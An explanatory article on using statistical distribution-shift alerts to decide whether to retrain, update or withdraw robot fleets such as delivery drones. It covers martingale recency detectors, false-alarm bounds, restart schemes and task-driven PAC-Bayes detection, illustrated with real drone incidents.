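# Using distribution-shift alerts to retrain, update or withdraw fleets of robots

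## Robots, distribution shift and the choices open to a fleet operator

A robot fleet is a set of robots or vehicles that run the same or closely related learned software under one operator or maker, such as delivery drones, driverless taxis or the robot arms in a warehouse. Engineers create this software by fitting a model to a large set of recorded examples, the training data, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The model then turns camera images and other sensor readings into judgements or movements. Its performance depends a good deal on whether the robots' surroundings still resemble the training data.

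Distribution shift is a change in the statistical make-up of what robots meet in use, relative to the training data or some other reference set. It often happens, for example when seasons change, lenses get dirty or the operator expands to a new city. One robot provides few chances to detect the shift, but a fleet repeats the same task thousands of times, and each complete run, or episode, adds an observation. Amazon's Prime Air drones fly nearly 6,000 packages a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*, or about 250 an hour averaged over 24 hours. An operator can use records on that scale to compute a shift alert, a signal that evidence from several episodes has crossed a preset threshold.

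After a distribution-shift alert, the fleet operator has to decide what to do, and the right decision depends on what has changed and what harm the change is doing. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses an imaginary drone delivery service to set out the problem. A similar imaginary fleet has several hundred identical drones, each with a downward camera and a learned model that judges from a picture of the customer's yard whether the drop zone is clear. Over the months, grit scratches the lens covers and the pictures lose contrast.

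### Three kinds of shift

Here x is the picture and y is the correct answer, "clear" or "blocked". The training data come from a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of picture and answer. The standard names for shifts depend on which part of that distribution changes.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the picture, stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone's vision model that engineers train on daytime images and the operator then uses at night. Scratched lens covers can also cause a covariate shift, at least at first. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list blurred camera images and degrading sensor mounts among the causes. Scratches make the pictures duller, but the right answer stays the same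 while the pictures keep enough detail to show whether a yard is blocked. Once the scratches hide a thin cable, a clear yard and a yard with a cable across it produce the same picture, and the right answer for that picture is less certain than it was in training. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives examples of how losing information can affect the covariate-shift property.

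Label shift is the reverse case, in which p(y) changes but p(x|y), how blocked and clear yards look, does not. Suppose the company expands into an older suburb where overhead wires block more of the yards. The model misses the same fraction of blocked yards as before, but it misses more in total because more yards are blocked.

Concept shift changes the correct answer for a given picture. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), Amazon designed its MK27 drone to be able to land in customers' back yards, while its successor, the MK30, drops packages from about 13 feet up. A garden table that rules out a landing might well leave room for a drop, in which case a model trained on labels for the older drone would misjudge a yard that looks the same as before. Hodge and colleagues restrict the term to cases in which p(x), the distribution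 of inputs, stays the same, as does *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). Sinha and colleagues apply it to fundamental changes in the process that generates the data, such as worn actuators that make a learned model of the drone's motion inaccurate.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, since no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. A detector that only compares new pictures with old ones will miss concept shift if p(x) has not changed. The fleet operator therefore also needs data on outcomes, such as complaints, damaged parcels and a hand-labelled sample of yards.

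### Anomaly, shift, poor performance and failure

An anomaly is a single unusual input or event, while a distribution shift is a property of many episodes. A performance drop means that the fleet does its task worse on a measure the operator cares about, such as accuracy or delivery time. A failure is an episode in which a robot does not complete its task or causes damage. These four often occur together, so people confuse them, but each can occur without the others.

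If one drone meets a hot-air balloon, steers round it and delivers its parcel, the encounter is only an anomaly. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when the distribution has not changed, because the training data held too few of them. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, say it is arguably impossible to tell a rare event from a shift without several samples.

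Real accidents raise the same problem. In November 2025 an Amazon drone clipped an overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, according to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*. Mint reports that in 2026 another caught a fibre-optic cable while lifting off from a yard in Huntington Woods, Michigan, lost a propeller and came down on the neighbour's garage. Two cable strikes in a service of this size could be a pattern or the ordinary rate of rare events. An operator can't tell which from the accidents alone, and would also want data on near misses and an estimate of how many yards have low cables.

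In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested how well shift can be detected from single pictures and from groups of pictures. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on others. On one of these, the accuracy of their smallest model fell from 98 per cent to 84 per cent. Methods that scored pictures one at a time were only moderately good at distinguishing the original collection from the new ones. At a 95 per cent true-positive rate, their false-positive rates ranged from 83 to 88 per cent. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 pictures generally did better and improved with larger windows, though some needed far more pictures than others. The collections differ in several ways at once, so these figures would not apply to shifts caused by scratched lenses.

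The scratches shift the distribution of pictures by slowly lowering their average contrast, but for months each picture looks ordinary and the parcels still land where they should. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which concerns monitors that predict a robot's failures, notes that unusual inputs need not cause failure. Counting successful deliveries is still not a safe substitute for monitoring inputs, because success rates can look fine until they collapse. Luo and colleagues compare the situation to a bolt that loosens slowly, stays serviceable, and then falls out. Other components may also compensate for the errors of a failing one, which hides the problem for longer.

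Performance can also fall without a distribution shift or a failure. For example, a software update may make the drones hover an extra minute before each drop, so that every parcel arrives late but intact, even though the yards and the weather are the same. A failure can also occur without a shift or a fall in performance. A motor bearing may break on an ordinary flight, with such breakages no more frequent than the maintenance schedule allows for, while the fleet performs no worse than last year and its operating conditions have not changed.

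Two drones crashed at Amazon's Oregon test range on 16 December 2024, in a serious case of failure without an evident shift. Flying in light rain, they cut power to their propellers within four minutes of each other, one at 217 feet and the other at 183, and fell. Claims Journal, carrying a Bloomberg report on National Transportation Safety Board documents, attributes the crashes to faulty readings from lidar, a laser sensor that estimates height, and the drones' software wrongly registered a landing. On that account, the relevant change was a software update that had made the sensors easier for rain to confuse. Engineers call this a regression, a fault that new software introduces into previously acceptable behaviour. A detector that monitors only the weather or the images could miss it.

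### Three timescales

Sinha and colleagues divide the problem by how long the system has to respond. Within a run, the software has to act on each input as it arrives. If an on-board monitor flags the yard model's output as unreliable, the drone still has to act, for example by landing or carrying on in a degraded state. The monitor has to allow for consequences, because missing a distant bird matters less than missing a nearby tree. The fallback can also be dangerous, since a drone that lands the moment its camera fails may come down on a busy road. After the Waco strike, Amazon's drone made what the company calls a "Safe Contingent Landing", a controlled descent with the motors off, which did not depend on whether cables had become more common in Texas.

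Over a whole episode, the inputs depend on one another. A drone that takes off in fog may fly the entire trip in fog, so a hundred foggy pictures from one flight can provide little more evidence than a single picture about the weather the fleet flies in. It matters more at this scale whether errors are scattered or persistent, because a long run of missed detections may be unacceptable even where a single one is tolerable. The planning software can also reduce the risk of failure, for instance by avoiding aggressive manoeuvres where the drone has little data.

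The longest timescale is the cycle in which the company deploys its drones, evaluates them, retrains the software and deploys again. Shift alerts belong to this cycle because the detectors work episode by episode. Luo and colleagues, for example, describe a detector that updates a running score after each episode and limits the false-alarm rate, the probability of an alert when nothing has shifted. They do not intend it to trigger safety interventions within an episode.

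An alert cannot replace an on-board emergency stop. The MK30 flies at about 67 miles an hour, or 30 metres a second, so a cable 60 metres ahead leaves it two seconds to react, while an alert can come only after other flights have finished. The absence of an alert also doesn't mean that the next flight is safe, because an anomaly can bring down a drone even when the fleet's data have not shifted. A larger fleet can produce an alert sooner, but not soon enough to help a drone already approaching a cable. Luo and colleagues note that with enough robots in service at once, even a rapid change can be detected in time to protect later runs, provided it does not make the robots fail immediately.

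The dependence runs the other way as well. An emergency stop may never trip while several hundred lens covers get steadily worse.

### What the operator can do

The responses below are listed roughly from quick and cheap to slow and expensive. Withdrawal, which means taking machines out of a service or out of use altogether, comes last because of its cost, though an operator can order it in minutes.

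| Response | What it fixes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Nothing, but a false alarm costs no deliveries | The lenses, the model and the flights |
| Collect data | Ignorance about which drones, places and hours account for the change | The drones' behaviour |
| Restrict | Exposure to the conditions in which the drones do badly | The underlying fault |
| Change software or maps | A known error in code, a setting or a site record | Causes nobody has identified, and worn parts |
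| Retrain | A mismatch between the training data and present conditions | Loose or broken hardware, and detail missing from the picture |
| Withdraw | The immediate risk from flying | The cause, until somebody repairs it |

Watching makes sense while the evidence is weak and the possible harm is small. Collecting data is difficult because a small drone can store only part of what its sensors record. Saving data only when something crashes isn't enough, as Sinha and colleagues explain, because failures are extremely rare in a reliable system even when its learned components often make errors. In the case of the scratched lenses, comparing drones can help identify the cause. If particular drones keep taking dull pictures as they move between sites, the lenses are the likely cause, but if the dull pictures are limited to one site, the cause is more likely the air.

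A restriction narrows the operating limits while the machines stay in service. These limits, which the industry calls the operational design domain, are the places, routes, weather and times in which a system is approved to run. Hodge and colleagues warn that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside them. But the limits do not match the training data, so a shift can also happen entirely inside them. For example, a drone may be approved for light rain although its model learned from very few rainy pictures. Our operator might stop flying at dusk, when contrast is poorest. This works for a while, but the scratches keep accumulating, and soon overcast afternoons are a problem too.

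An operator can change maps or procedures very quickly. In October 2025 two Prime Air drones hit the boom of a construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Amazon paused its deliveries in the state on a Thursday and planned to resume the next day, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. The company said its internal review had found no issue with the drones or their technology, and it added visual inspections of the landscape for moving obstructions. Federal investigators had not yet established a cause. Such inspections help only with the cranes that inspectors find, because they don't improve a drone's own ability to detect one. Changes to the flight software can address more cases, but they also risk another regression like the one in Oregon.

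Retraining is often the first response people think of to distribution shift, and it suits some shifts. For example, new pictures of the older suburb would help the yard model there. Sinha and colleagues caution that adding operational data to the training set may not remove misleading correlations or help with extremely rare failures, and that training for the best average performance can make a model worse at an uncommon task to improve it at a common one. Hodge and colleagues add that the shift detector and the documented safety argument may need revision too, and the operator would still need to calculate separately whether all this is worth the cost.

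When camera mounts have slipped by a different angle on each drone and are still slipping, repairing the mounts works better than retraining the shared model. Retraining can at best teach the model a compromise among tilts that will soon be out of date, and it may make the model worse on drones whose cameras are still straight. Retraining can help more with scratched lenses, because a model can learn to cope with low contrast, but it cannot recover a cable that no longer shows in the picture.

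The remaining option is withdrawal, which Amazon used in early 2025. It had launched its MK30 drone commercially the previous November, around Phoenix and in College Station, Texas. Amazon wrote that it had expected more dust in Phoenix, and that flight data showed dust could sometimes interfere with an altitude sensor. In extremely rare cases, this might have given a drone a wrong reading of its position relative to the ground. The company reported no safety issue in service, but it grounded the whole fleet from 17 January while it changed the software. GeekWire reported that the pause would last until the Federal Aviation Administration approved the updates, which it did on 12 March.

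This account comes from Amazon itself. The Oregon crashes, which also involved height readings, had happened a month before, but Amazon said they were not the primary reason for the pause. Neither Amazon's account nor the press reports mention a statistical alert; people found the problem in the flight data. Grounding the drones removed the immediate risk, and the software change fixed the problem. Flying's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reported that the drones returned after about two months. Customers in College Station, where the air was less dusty, went without deliveries for as long as those in Arizona.

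## A shift alert with a limited false-alarm rate: the Stanford recency detector

Luo and colleagues at Stanford University designed their detector for gradual changes, such as the slow scratching of the drones' lenses. The detector gives a classifier two episodes, one from past records and one that a robot has just completed, and the classifier predicts which is newer. If nothing has shifted, the episodes contain no clue to their order, and the classifier is right half the time. If it is right much more often, the new episodes probably differ from the old ones.

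### The guessing game

Each episode is represented by one data point, such as an image picked at random from a flight. The operator divides past episodes into three separate sets: a random sample that stays unused until monitoring begins (the held-back set), older episodes, and more recent ones. A small neural network then trains on shuffled pairs, each with one older and one more recent episode. Nobody has to label the images, because the flight log already records their order.

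After every new flight, the detector goes through four steps:

1. It draws an episode at random from the held-back set and pairs it with the new one.
2. The network guesses which of the two is newer.
3. The score goes up if the guess was right and down if it was wrong, and an alert follows if the score has reached a threshold.
4. The new episode joins the set of recent ones, and the network trains a little further.

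The last step matters when the records contain no example of the change. A network that was never trained on pictures from a scratched lens can't reliably recognize scratches at first, and it learns what they look like from the first pictures taken through one. In the Stanford experiments, each update took less than two seconds on a laptop.

After n episodes with S_n correct guesses, the score is

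M_n = e^(S_n) / ((1 + e)/2)^n

and it starts at 1. Since e is about 2.718, the denominator grows by a factor of 1.859 per episode. A correct guess therefore multiplies the score by 2.718/1.859, or about 1.46, and a wrong one by 1/1.859, or about 0.54. These two factors average exactly 1, so if every guess is a fair coin toss, the expected next score equals the present one. A running score with this property is a martingale. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes 46 per cent of what she has, at even odds, on each guess being right.

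Luo and colleagues issue an alert when the score reaches 100. Twelve correct guesses in a row bring it to about 95 and a thirteenth to about 140, so an alert takes at least thirteen episodes, and longer if the classifier makes mistakes. If the classifier's accuracy is p, the logarithm of the score changes on average by p − 0.62 per episode, and it must reach 4.61, the logarithm of 100. That takes about 26 episodes at 80 per cent accuracy, 58 at 70 per cent and 150 at 65 per cent. Below about 62 per cent the score tends to fall, even though a classifier that is right 60 per cent of the time over many hundreds of episodes has clearly found a difference.

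The problem is that the stake is too large for so small an advantage. A gambler who knew the accuracy was 60 per cent would stake only 20 per cent of her money each time, and would reach 100 after about 230 episodes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, study a closely related game in which the stake adapts to earlier results. They prove that if the best classifier of the chosen type is right more than half the time, a test using it will eventually give an alert. They also consider bets that grow with the classifier's confidence, so that a wrong guess made with low confidence loses little money.

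### What the 1 per cent covers

The limit on false alarms comes from Doob's inequality. For a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero, the probability of ever reaching a level C is at most 1/C. If the gambler quits as soon as she has 100, and she gets there with probability q, her expected money at the end is at least 100q. In a fair game, that expectation can't exceed the 1 she started with, so q is at most 1 per cent. Papers on testing by betting usually cite Ville's inequality for the same bound.

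The 1 per cent limit on the chance of a false alarm covers the detector's whole run, so our operator can check the score after every flight, for as long as the fleet flies, without exceeding it. An ordinary significance test at the 1 per cent level, repeated after every flight, would give false alarms far more often.

The false-alarm rate is also the probability of an alert when there is no shift, not the probability that an alert is false. Suppose a real shift occurs in one monitoring run out of a hundred and the detector always catches it. With a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate, the other 99 runs can yield up to 0.99 false alarms on average, so about half of all alerts could be false. Luo and colleagues write that operators should heed any alert because the false-alarm rate is low. That is sound advice if heeding an alert means investigating it, but for an expensive response the operator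 also needs some idea of how common shifts are.

There is no similar guarantee on how quickly the detector will find a shift. Some shifts are so small that any detector would need a very large number of episodes to find them, and Luo and colleagues only measure how quickly theirs detects shifts in practice.

### Fair guesses need fresh partners

Doob's inequality applies only if each guess has an even chance of being right, whatever the results of the earlier guesses. It isn't enough for each guess to be right half the time on average. If there were a 50 per cent chance that every guess was right and a 50 per cent chance that every guess was wrong, each guess taken alone would be right half the time. But the false-alarm rate would be 50 per cent, because a run of correct guesses takes the score past 100 at the thirteenth episode.

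In their formal proof, Luo and colleagues assume only that the guesses are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their probability. The all-right-or-all-wrong sequence satisfies this assumption. They treat the guesses as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, then average over the bias as if earlier tosses had revealed nothing about it. Podkopaev and Ramdas explicitly state the stronger condition that each bet must be fair given everything observed so far.

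The recency detector can meet the stronger condition if each new episode is paired with a held-back episode that has not been used in any earlier guess. When nothing has shifted, all the episodes are exchangeable, so swapping the two members of the pair doesn't change the probability of the whole record. The swap also doesn't change the training data, the earlier pairs or the earlier guesses. Given all of these, each member of the pair is therefore equally likely to be the new one, and the network guesses correctly with probability one half, however it was trained.

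This argument fails if the operator reuses held-back pictures, because swapping the new flight with a used partner would also alter an earlier pair. In the extreme case, the operator compares every new picture with the same held-back one, and the classifier always picks the duller of the two as newer. If the held-back picture is brighter than 70 per cent of ordinary pictures, the classifier will be right 70 per cent of the time without any shift. There is a 38 per cent chance that the held-back picture is brighter than 62 per cent of ordinary ones, in which case the score climbs until it gives a false alarm, so the detector's false-alarm rate would be at least 38 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

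Random draws from a large held-back set mostly average this out. With 213 held-back pictures, as in one of the Stanford experiments, the same classifier's accuracy would typically differ from 50 per cent by about two percentage points, leaving it well below the 62 per cent at which the score starts to grow. An adaptive gambler is more prone to false alarms because she could learn to exploit an accuracy of 52 per cent, which would be enough to cause one within about 6,000 episodes.

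Luo and colleagues do not say whether a past episode returns to the pool after it is paired with a new one. Their trials without a shift had only 200 past episodes for both training and comparison with 200 new ones, so any trial that ran to the end must have paired some past episodes more than once.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) deals with the same bias in detectors that keep one fixed reference set. Such a detector ranks each new episode against the reference episodes on a scale from 0 to 1, and its gambler bets that the ranks will lie above or below 0.5. Following earlier work, Liu and colleagues charge her a fee on every bet to cover the error in the reference set. She makes money only if the rank falls on her side of 0.5 by more than the fee. One standard formula, set to allow a 1 per cent chance that the fee is too small, gives a fee of 0.11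 for 213 reference episodes and 0.016 for 10,000. The overall false-alarm rate is then at most about 2 per cent, with 1 per cent from the bets and 1 per cent from the chance that the fee is too small.

Using a fresh partner for each test avoids the penalty for reuse but uses up data. A fleet that makes 6,000 flights a day and tests them all would need 6,000 new partners a day. But Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retrain or not retrain* that a detector can test just a selection of the data the model works on. Our operator could draw 100 flights a day at random from the whole fleet, which would use 36,500 held-back episodes a year.

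### A taxiing aircraft and a docking robot

Luo and colleagues first tested the detector on an aircraft taxiing along a runway in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. They recorded 1,000 runs at different times of day and took one image from each. They used the 639 morning and afternoon runs as past records and gave the detector the evening runs in time order as new data. Over 100 trials, the alert came after an average of 14.45 evening runs. The minimum is 13, so the network must have made very few wrong guesses.

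They compared it with two conformal martingales, an older type of detector. A conformal detector scores how strange each episode looks, here by the distance from its picture to the nearest training example. It then ranks the latest score among all those so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a shift, the ranks are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, whatever the pictures show, so a gambler who bets on high or low ranks cannot expect to gain.

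| Detector | Mean episodes to alert | Missed shifts in 100 trials | Mean time of alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency detector | 14.45 | 0 | 5:12 pm |
| Conformal martingale on raw images | 161.18 | 34 | 7:25 pm |
| Conformal martingale on features from a pre-trained network | 37.44 | 1 | 5:30 pm |

A separate simulation shows how these delays would affect the aircraft. Steered by a vision model trained on morning images, the aircraft consistently failed to taxi down the runway after about 6:20 pm. The recency detector and the feature-based martingale gave alerts before that time, but the martingale on raw images gave its alert over an hour after the failures began.

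The day-to-night test suits the recency detector because its network had already learned to tell morning from afternoon, and evening light continues the same trend. In a second test, the researchers tilted the camera slightly, a change that did not appear in the records. The detector still caught it in all 100 trials, after 21.8 episodes on average, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials with the camera straight.

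Nightfall is not a shift for a fleet that flies every evening, but a detector that takes flights in time order could respond to it daily. Vovk and colleagues recommend adding new observations in shuffled batches so that irrelevant patterns do not break exchangeability. Our operator could shuffle its 100 test flights at the end of each day, but it would then learn about a sudden change some hours later. Shuffling within days does not remove differences between weekdays and weekends or between seasons, so the reference episodes have to cover those as well.

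In 300 further trials without a shift, the recency detector gave two false alarms (0.67 per cent), at episodes 44 and 57. With perfectly fair guesses and an unlimited run, the true rate would lie between 0.68 and 1 per cent, because the last correct guess can raise the score at most 46 per cent above the threshold. The result is consistent with the theory, but two false alarms are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.4 per cent.

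The detector's advantage depends on the data. When the data shifted from white wines to red, each described by 11 measurements, it needed 16.4 episodes to detect the shift, and the conformal martingale needed 22.1. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was the fastest of the three methods for nine of 15 kinds of image damage. But for JPEG compression, it took 315.8 episodes, while the feature-based martingale took 36.1.

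The hardware test used a free-flyer, a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and manoeuvres with gas thrusters, as a spacecraft would. It had to steer by camera to within 10 centimetres of a point in front of a docking target in 20 seconds. After each episode, the researchers covered a little more of the target with a white strip to imitate paint chipping off with every docking. The detector gave an alert at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. Neither conformal martingale gave an alert before that failure.

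By the formula, an alert at episode 21 means 18 correct guesses and three wrong ones. The nine episodes of warning come from a single sequence of damage, and a faster-growing scratch would have left less warning. The result shows that an early alert is possible on a real robot, but not how much warning to expect.

### The cost of a quiet month

In all of these tests that included a shift, the shift was present from the start of monitoring or began in the first few episodes. In a working fleet, a shift may come after months without one, and a running score gets worse at detecting it during those months.

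The reason is that a win and a loss together leave the gambler with 1.46 × 0.54, or about 79 per cent of her money. If guesses are fair, the logarithm of the score falls by 0.12 per episode on average. The expected score remains 1 only because of very rare runs of luck. After 30 quiet days with 100 test flights a day, a typical score is around 10^−156. If a dust storm then scratches all the lenses and the network is right 80 per cent of the time from then on, the score takes about 2,030 test flights, or 20 days, to reach 100. If the same shift had happened on the first day, it would have taken about six hours.

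Vovk and colleagues treat this as a well-known weakness and address it with the CUSUM procedure, an old remedy from quality control. Before each update, the procedure raises any score below 1 back to 1, so the score never has to make up for earlier losses when a shift comes late. The guarantee is weaker, however, because a false alarm will eventually occur and the threshold only sets a lower limit on the average wait for it. With 36,500 test flights a year, a threshold of 36,500 means that the average wait from the start of monitoring to a false alarm is at least a year.

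The time before a false alarm can vary widely around its average. Vovk and colleagues simulated a similar procedure, Shiryaev–Roberts, which adds up the evidence from all possible starting points, whereas CUSUM takes the largest. They aimed for an average of a million observations before a false alarm, but a quarter of the runs gave one before 320,000.

An operator who wants to keep the 1 per cent limit can restart the score in another way. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) divides the initial money among many gamblers, with one starting at each episode. The shares add up to no more than 1, so the total is still a fair game and Doob's inequality still holds. A gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. Her share is tiny, but her money grows exponentially, so starting with so little delays her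 only slightly.

The figures in the table are based on an assumed 100 test flights a day and 80 per cent accuracy after the shift. For the weighted restarts, gambler j receives a share of 1/(j(j + 1)).

| Score | Limit on false alarms | Test flights to alert, shift on day one | Test flights to alert, after 30 quiet days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running score, threshold 100 | At most 1 per cent, ever | 26 | 2,030 |
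| Weighted restarts, threshold 100 | At most 1 per cent, ever | 30 | 115 |
| CUSUM, threshold 36,500 | Average wait of at least a year | 59 | 59 |

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the detection delay of a single running score can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period before a shift, while with restarts it grows only with the logarithm of that length. In one of their simulations, the restarted score was about 350 times faster at detecting the shift that came latest. Liu and colleagues prove that some logarithmic growth is unavoidable for any detector that limits the probability of ever giving a false alarm. After 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations, their own restarting detector found shifts two to five times faster than earlier conformal methods.

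The shares matter because every restart with a full stake adds another chance of a false alarm. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a restarting score that gave false alarms on at most 1 per cent of unshifted test streams for each of four classifiers. That rate was measured on those streams, and a proven limit would require dividing the error budget among the restarts or calibrating the threshold over the whole period of intended use. If our operator reset the score to 1 every morning and used a threshold of 100, there could be up to 3.65 false alarms a year on average.

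### One alert for the fleet or one for each drone

At 80 per cent accuracy, an alert requires 26 episodes. A drone that makes 20 deliveries a day takes more than a day to supply them. A fleet of 300 such drones flying round the clock takes about six minutes if the operator tests every flight.

Pooling works well when the shift affects most of the fleet. When it affects only a few drones, the others dilute the signal, because the network's guesses about their flights are still right only half the time. Suppose 30 of the 300 drones have badly scratched lenses and the network recognises all their pictures. Its accuracy over the whole fleet is 55 per cent, and the pooled score falls. With the fixed stake, the score grows on average only if more than 24 per cent of the tested flights come from affected drones.

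Separate monitors avoid the dilution but multiply the chances of a false alarm. If 1,000 drones each have a monitor with a threshold of 100, the operator may get an average of 10 false alarms even when there is no shift. Raising the threshold to 100,000 limits each monitor's chance of a false alarm to one in 100,000, which brings the fleet's chance of having any false alarm back to at most 1 per cent. An alert then takes at least 31 correct guesses in a row instead of 13. At 80 per cent accuracy, it takes about 64 flights, or more than three days for a drone that makes 20 a day.

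*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) offers a threshold that drops when several monitors have high scores at once. With 1,000 drones, the operator may report r of them as changed if each scores at least 100,000/r. A drone reported alone needs a score of at least 100,000, but the operator can report 100 drones together if each scores at least 1,000. With martingale scores, this rule limits the expected share of reported drones that haven't changed to 1 per cent, whenever the operator chooses to report. It doesn't limit the chance of making at least one false report once some drones have changed.

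The two kinds of alert can be useful together. A pooled score can combine weak evidence from many drones to show that something has changed, but identifying a particular drone requires enough evidence from that drone. For scratched lenses, the operator needs to know which drones have them so that somebody can replace the covers.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas do not require the drones to be independent of one another, but each monitor must stay fair given the past records of all the drones, and bad weather can break that condition. Suppose 50 drones fly through one storm, and each time the network picks the rainy picture as the newer one. Each drone multiplies the pooled score by about 1.46, so together they raise it by a factor of about 180 million. If the storm counted as one observation, the factor would be about 1.46.

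Such an alert is false if storms are no more frequent than they were in the reference period. The weather has not shifted, but the flights are not exchangeable, since 50 rainy flights in a row are much more likely than the same 50 scattered over a month. A higher threshold doesn't fix this, because the calculation behind it assumes fair guesses. Even a monitor for one drone can fail this way if the drone makes 13 flights in the same storm.

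Dependence between successive observations itself violates exchangeability, and *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) describes a betting test designed to detect it. To avoid mistaking this dependence for a shift, the operator can test only one flight per storm, or one per region and day, and accept a longer delay. Luo and colleagues similarly take only one of the roughly 30 images from each taxiing run.

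### Starting again after an alert

Once the score reaches 100, the operator has to reset the detector, and what to reset depends on the response. If mechanics fit new lens covers, the pictures should look as they did before, so the unused held-back episodes are still a suitable reference. The operator then has to remove the pictures taken through scratched covers from the network's set of recent episodes and set the score back to 1.

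If the operator instead retrains the yard model to cope with dull pictures, the old reference set is out of date, and the detector would keep raising alerts about the scratched lenses, a problem already known. It needs a new reference set from flights after the change, including a new held-back sample. Collecting 639 episodes, as many as in the taxiing experiment, would take the operator about a week at 100 test flights a day, and until then the detector cannot compare new flights with the new normal. Adding new flights to the reference set automatically would avoid this gap but make a slow shift harder to detect. Vovk and colleagues observed this in one of their wine experiments, where the score stopped growing once enough red wines had joined the ranking.

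Their detectors also need a reset each time the predictor is retrained, because they can measure strangeness using the predictor itself, for example by its errors. Each round of training then produces a new martingale as well as a new predictor. The method splits the training data into three parts and trains three monitoring models, each on two parts, with the third left for comparison. The operator retrains when two of the three scores reach 100, or when two of three CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts scores reach a higher threshold meant for late shifts. In the version that schedules retraining after a million observations, the probability of a false alarm before then is at most 3 per cent. The recency detector does not use the yard model to compute its score, so a new yard model alone does not invalidate that score.

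Each restart also adds another chance of a false alarm, so ten successive monitoring periods with a 1 per cent limit each can have a combined false-alarm probability of up to 10 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent, the operator could allow 0.5 per cent for the first period, 0.25 per cent for the second and so on, which raises the threshold to 200 for the first period and 400 for the second.

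Resetting the detector after every harmless change would soon become tedious. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights the reference data so that its detector adapts to mild changes in the inputs and gives an alarm when a change is too severe to adapt to. A plain recency score cannot tell these two kinds of change apart, and we need other evidence to find out whether a shift harms the task.

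An alert also doesn't show which flights to use for retraining. Vovk and colleagues suggest, but did not test, running a martingale backwards from the most recent data until it detects a loss of exchangeability, then retraining on the data it has covered. This should work better for a sudden change, such as a new camera, than for scratches that build up over months. With scratches, the date at which the martingale crossed its threshold would depend as much on the amount of data as on the condition of the lenses.

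## Tests for whether a shift harms the task and what caused it

When the recency detector alerts our operator to dull pictures, the operator still doesn't know whether the yard model is making more mistakes or whether the lenses are to blame. The operator must measure how well the drones do their task to find out about the mistakes, and needs several signals from the same flights to find the cause.

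### A bound on the cost of a policy

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) designed a detector that responds only when a robot does its task worse than in training. They start with a policy, the learned program that turns a robot's observations into actions, and score each episode from 0 to 1, with 1 the worst. A grasping arm scores 0 if it lifts the object properly and 1 if it doesn't, so its average score is its failure rate. The robot must be able to measure the score by the end of the episode, for example with a camera that shows whether the gripper is holding anything.

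The average cost in the training environments is usually too optimistic, because training has fitted the policy to them. PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory, provides a margin to allow for this. Before seeing the training data, the engineers choose a probability distribution over policies, the prior P₀. Training turns it into a new distribution, the posterior P, from which they draw one policy to use. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of that policy in new environments of the same kind is at most

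C̄ = C_S + √R, where R = (D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / 2m

Here C_S is the policy's average cost in the m training environments, and D₂, the Rényi divergence, measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior. The margin shrinks as m grows, and is at least 0.033 with 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01.

The robot then works in n new environments, where its average cost is C_S′. The detector reports a harmful shift if

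C_S′ − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n) > C̄

The square root allows for chance failures in a small batch. If the bound is 0.1, δ is 0.01 and δ′ is 0.04, an alert requires at least six failures in ten attempts, or 23 in a hundred. A similar comparison with a lower bound on the training cost can show that the robot is doing no worse than in training. If neither comparison is conclusive, the result is "unknown".

If the expected cost has not risen, the probability of an alert is at most δ + δ′, or 5 per cent in this example. The operator can set a separate limit on the probability of a wrong all-clear, which Farid and colleagues call the false-negative rate. An "unknown" result doesn't count as a false negative, so a detector could return "unknown" for every harmful shift and stay within the limit. As with the recency detector, the share of alerts that are false also depends on how common harmful shifts are.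 Farid and colleagues' claim that a flagged environment is harmless with probability at most δ + δ′ therefore doesn't follow.

### Mugs, bowls and wind

Farid and colleagues trained a Franka Panda robot arm in simulation to grasp 500 different mugs, and reported a bound of 0.1 on its failure rate. By the formula above, the margin alone would be at least 0.14 for 500 mugs, so they presumably used a tighter calculation. When they gave the arm bowls instead, the detector flagged the change after four bowls in simulation and three on the real arm. But they recalculated the result after each attempt, and the 5 per cent limit applies only to a single batch whose size is fixed in advance.

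In another test, they spread the mugs over increasingly wide areas and made ten attempts at each width. The detector flagged the real arm's performance when the width reached 0.5 metres.

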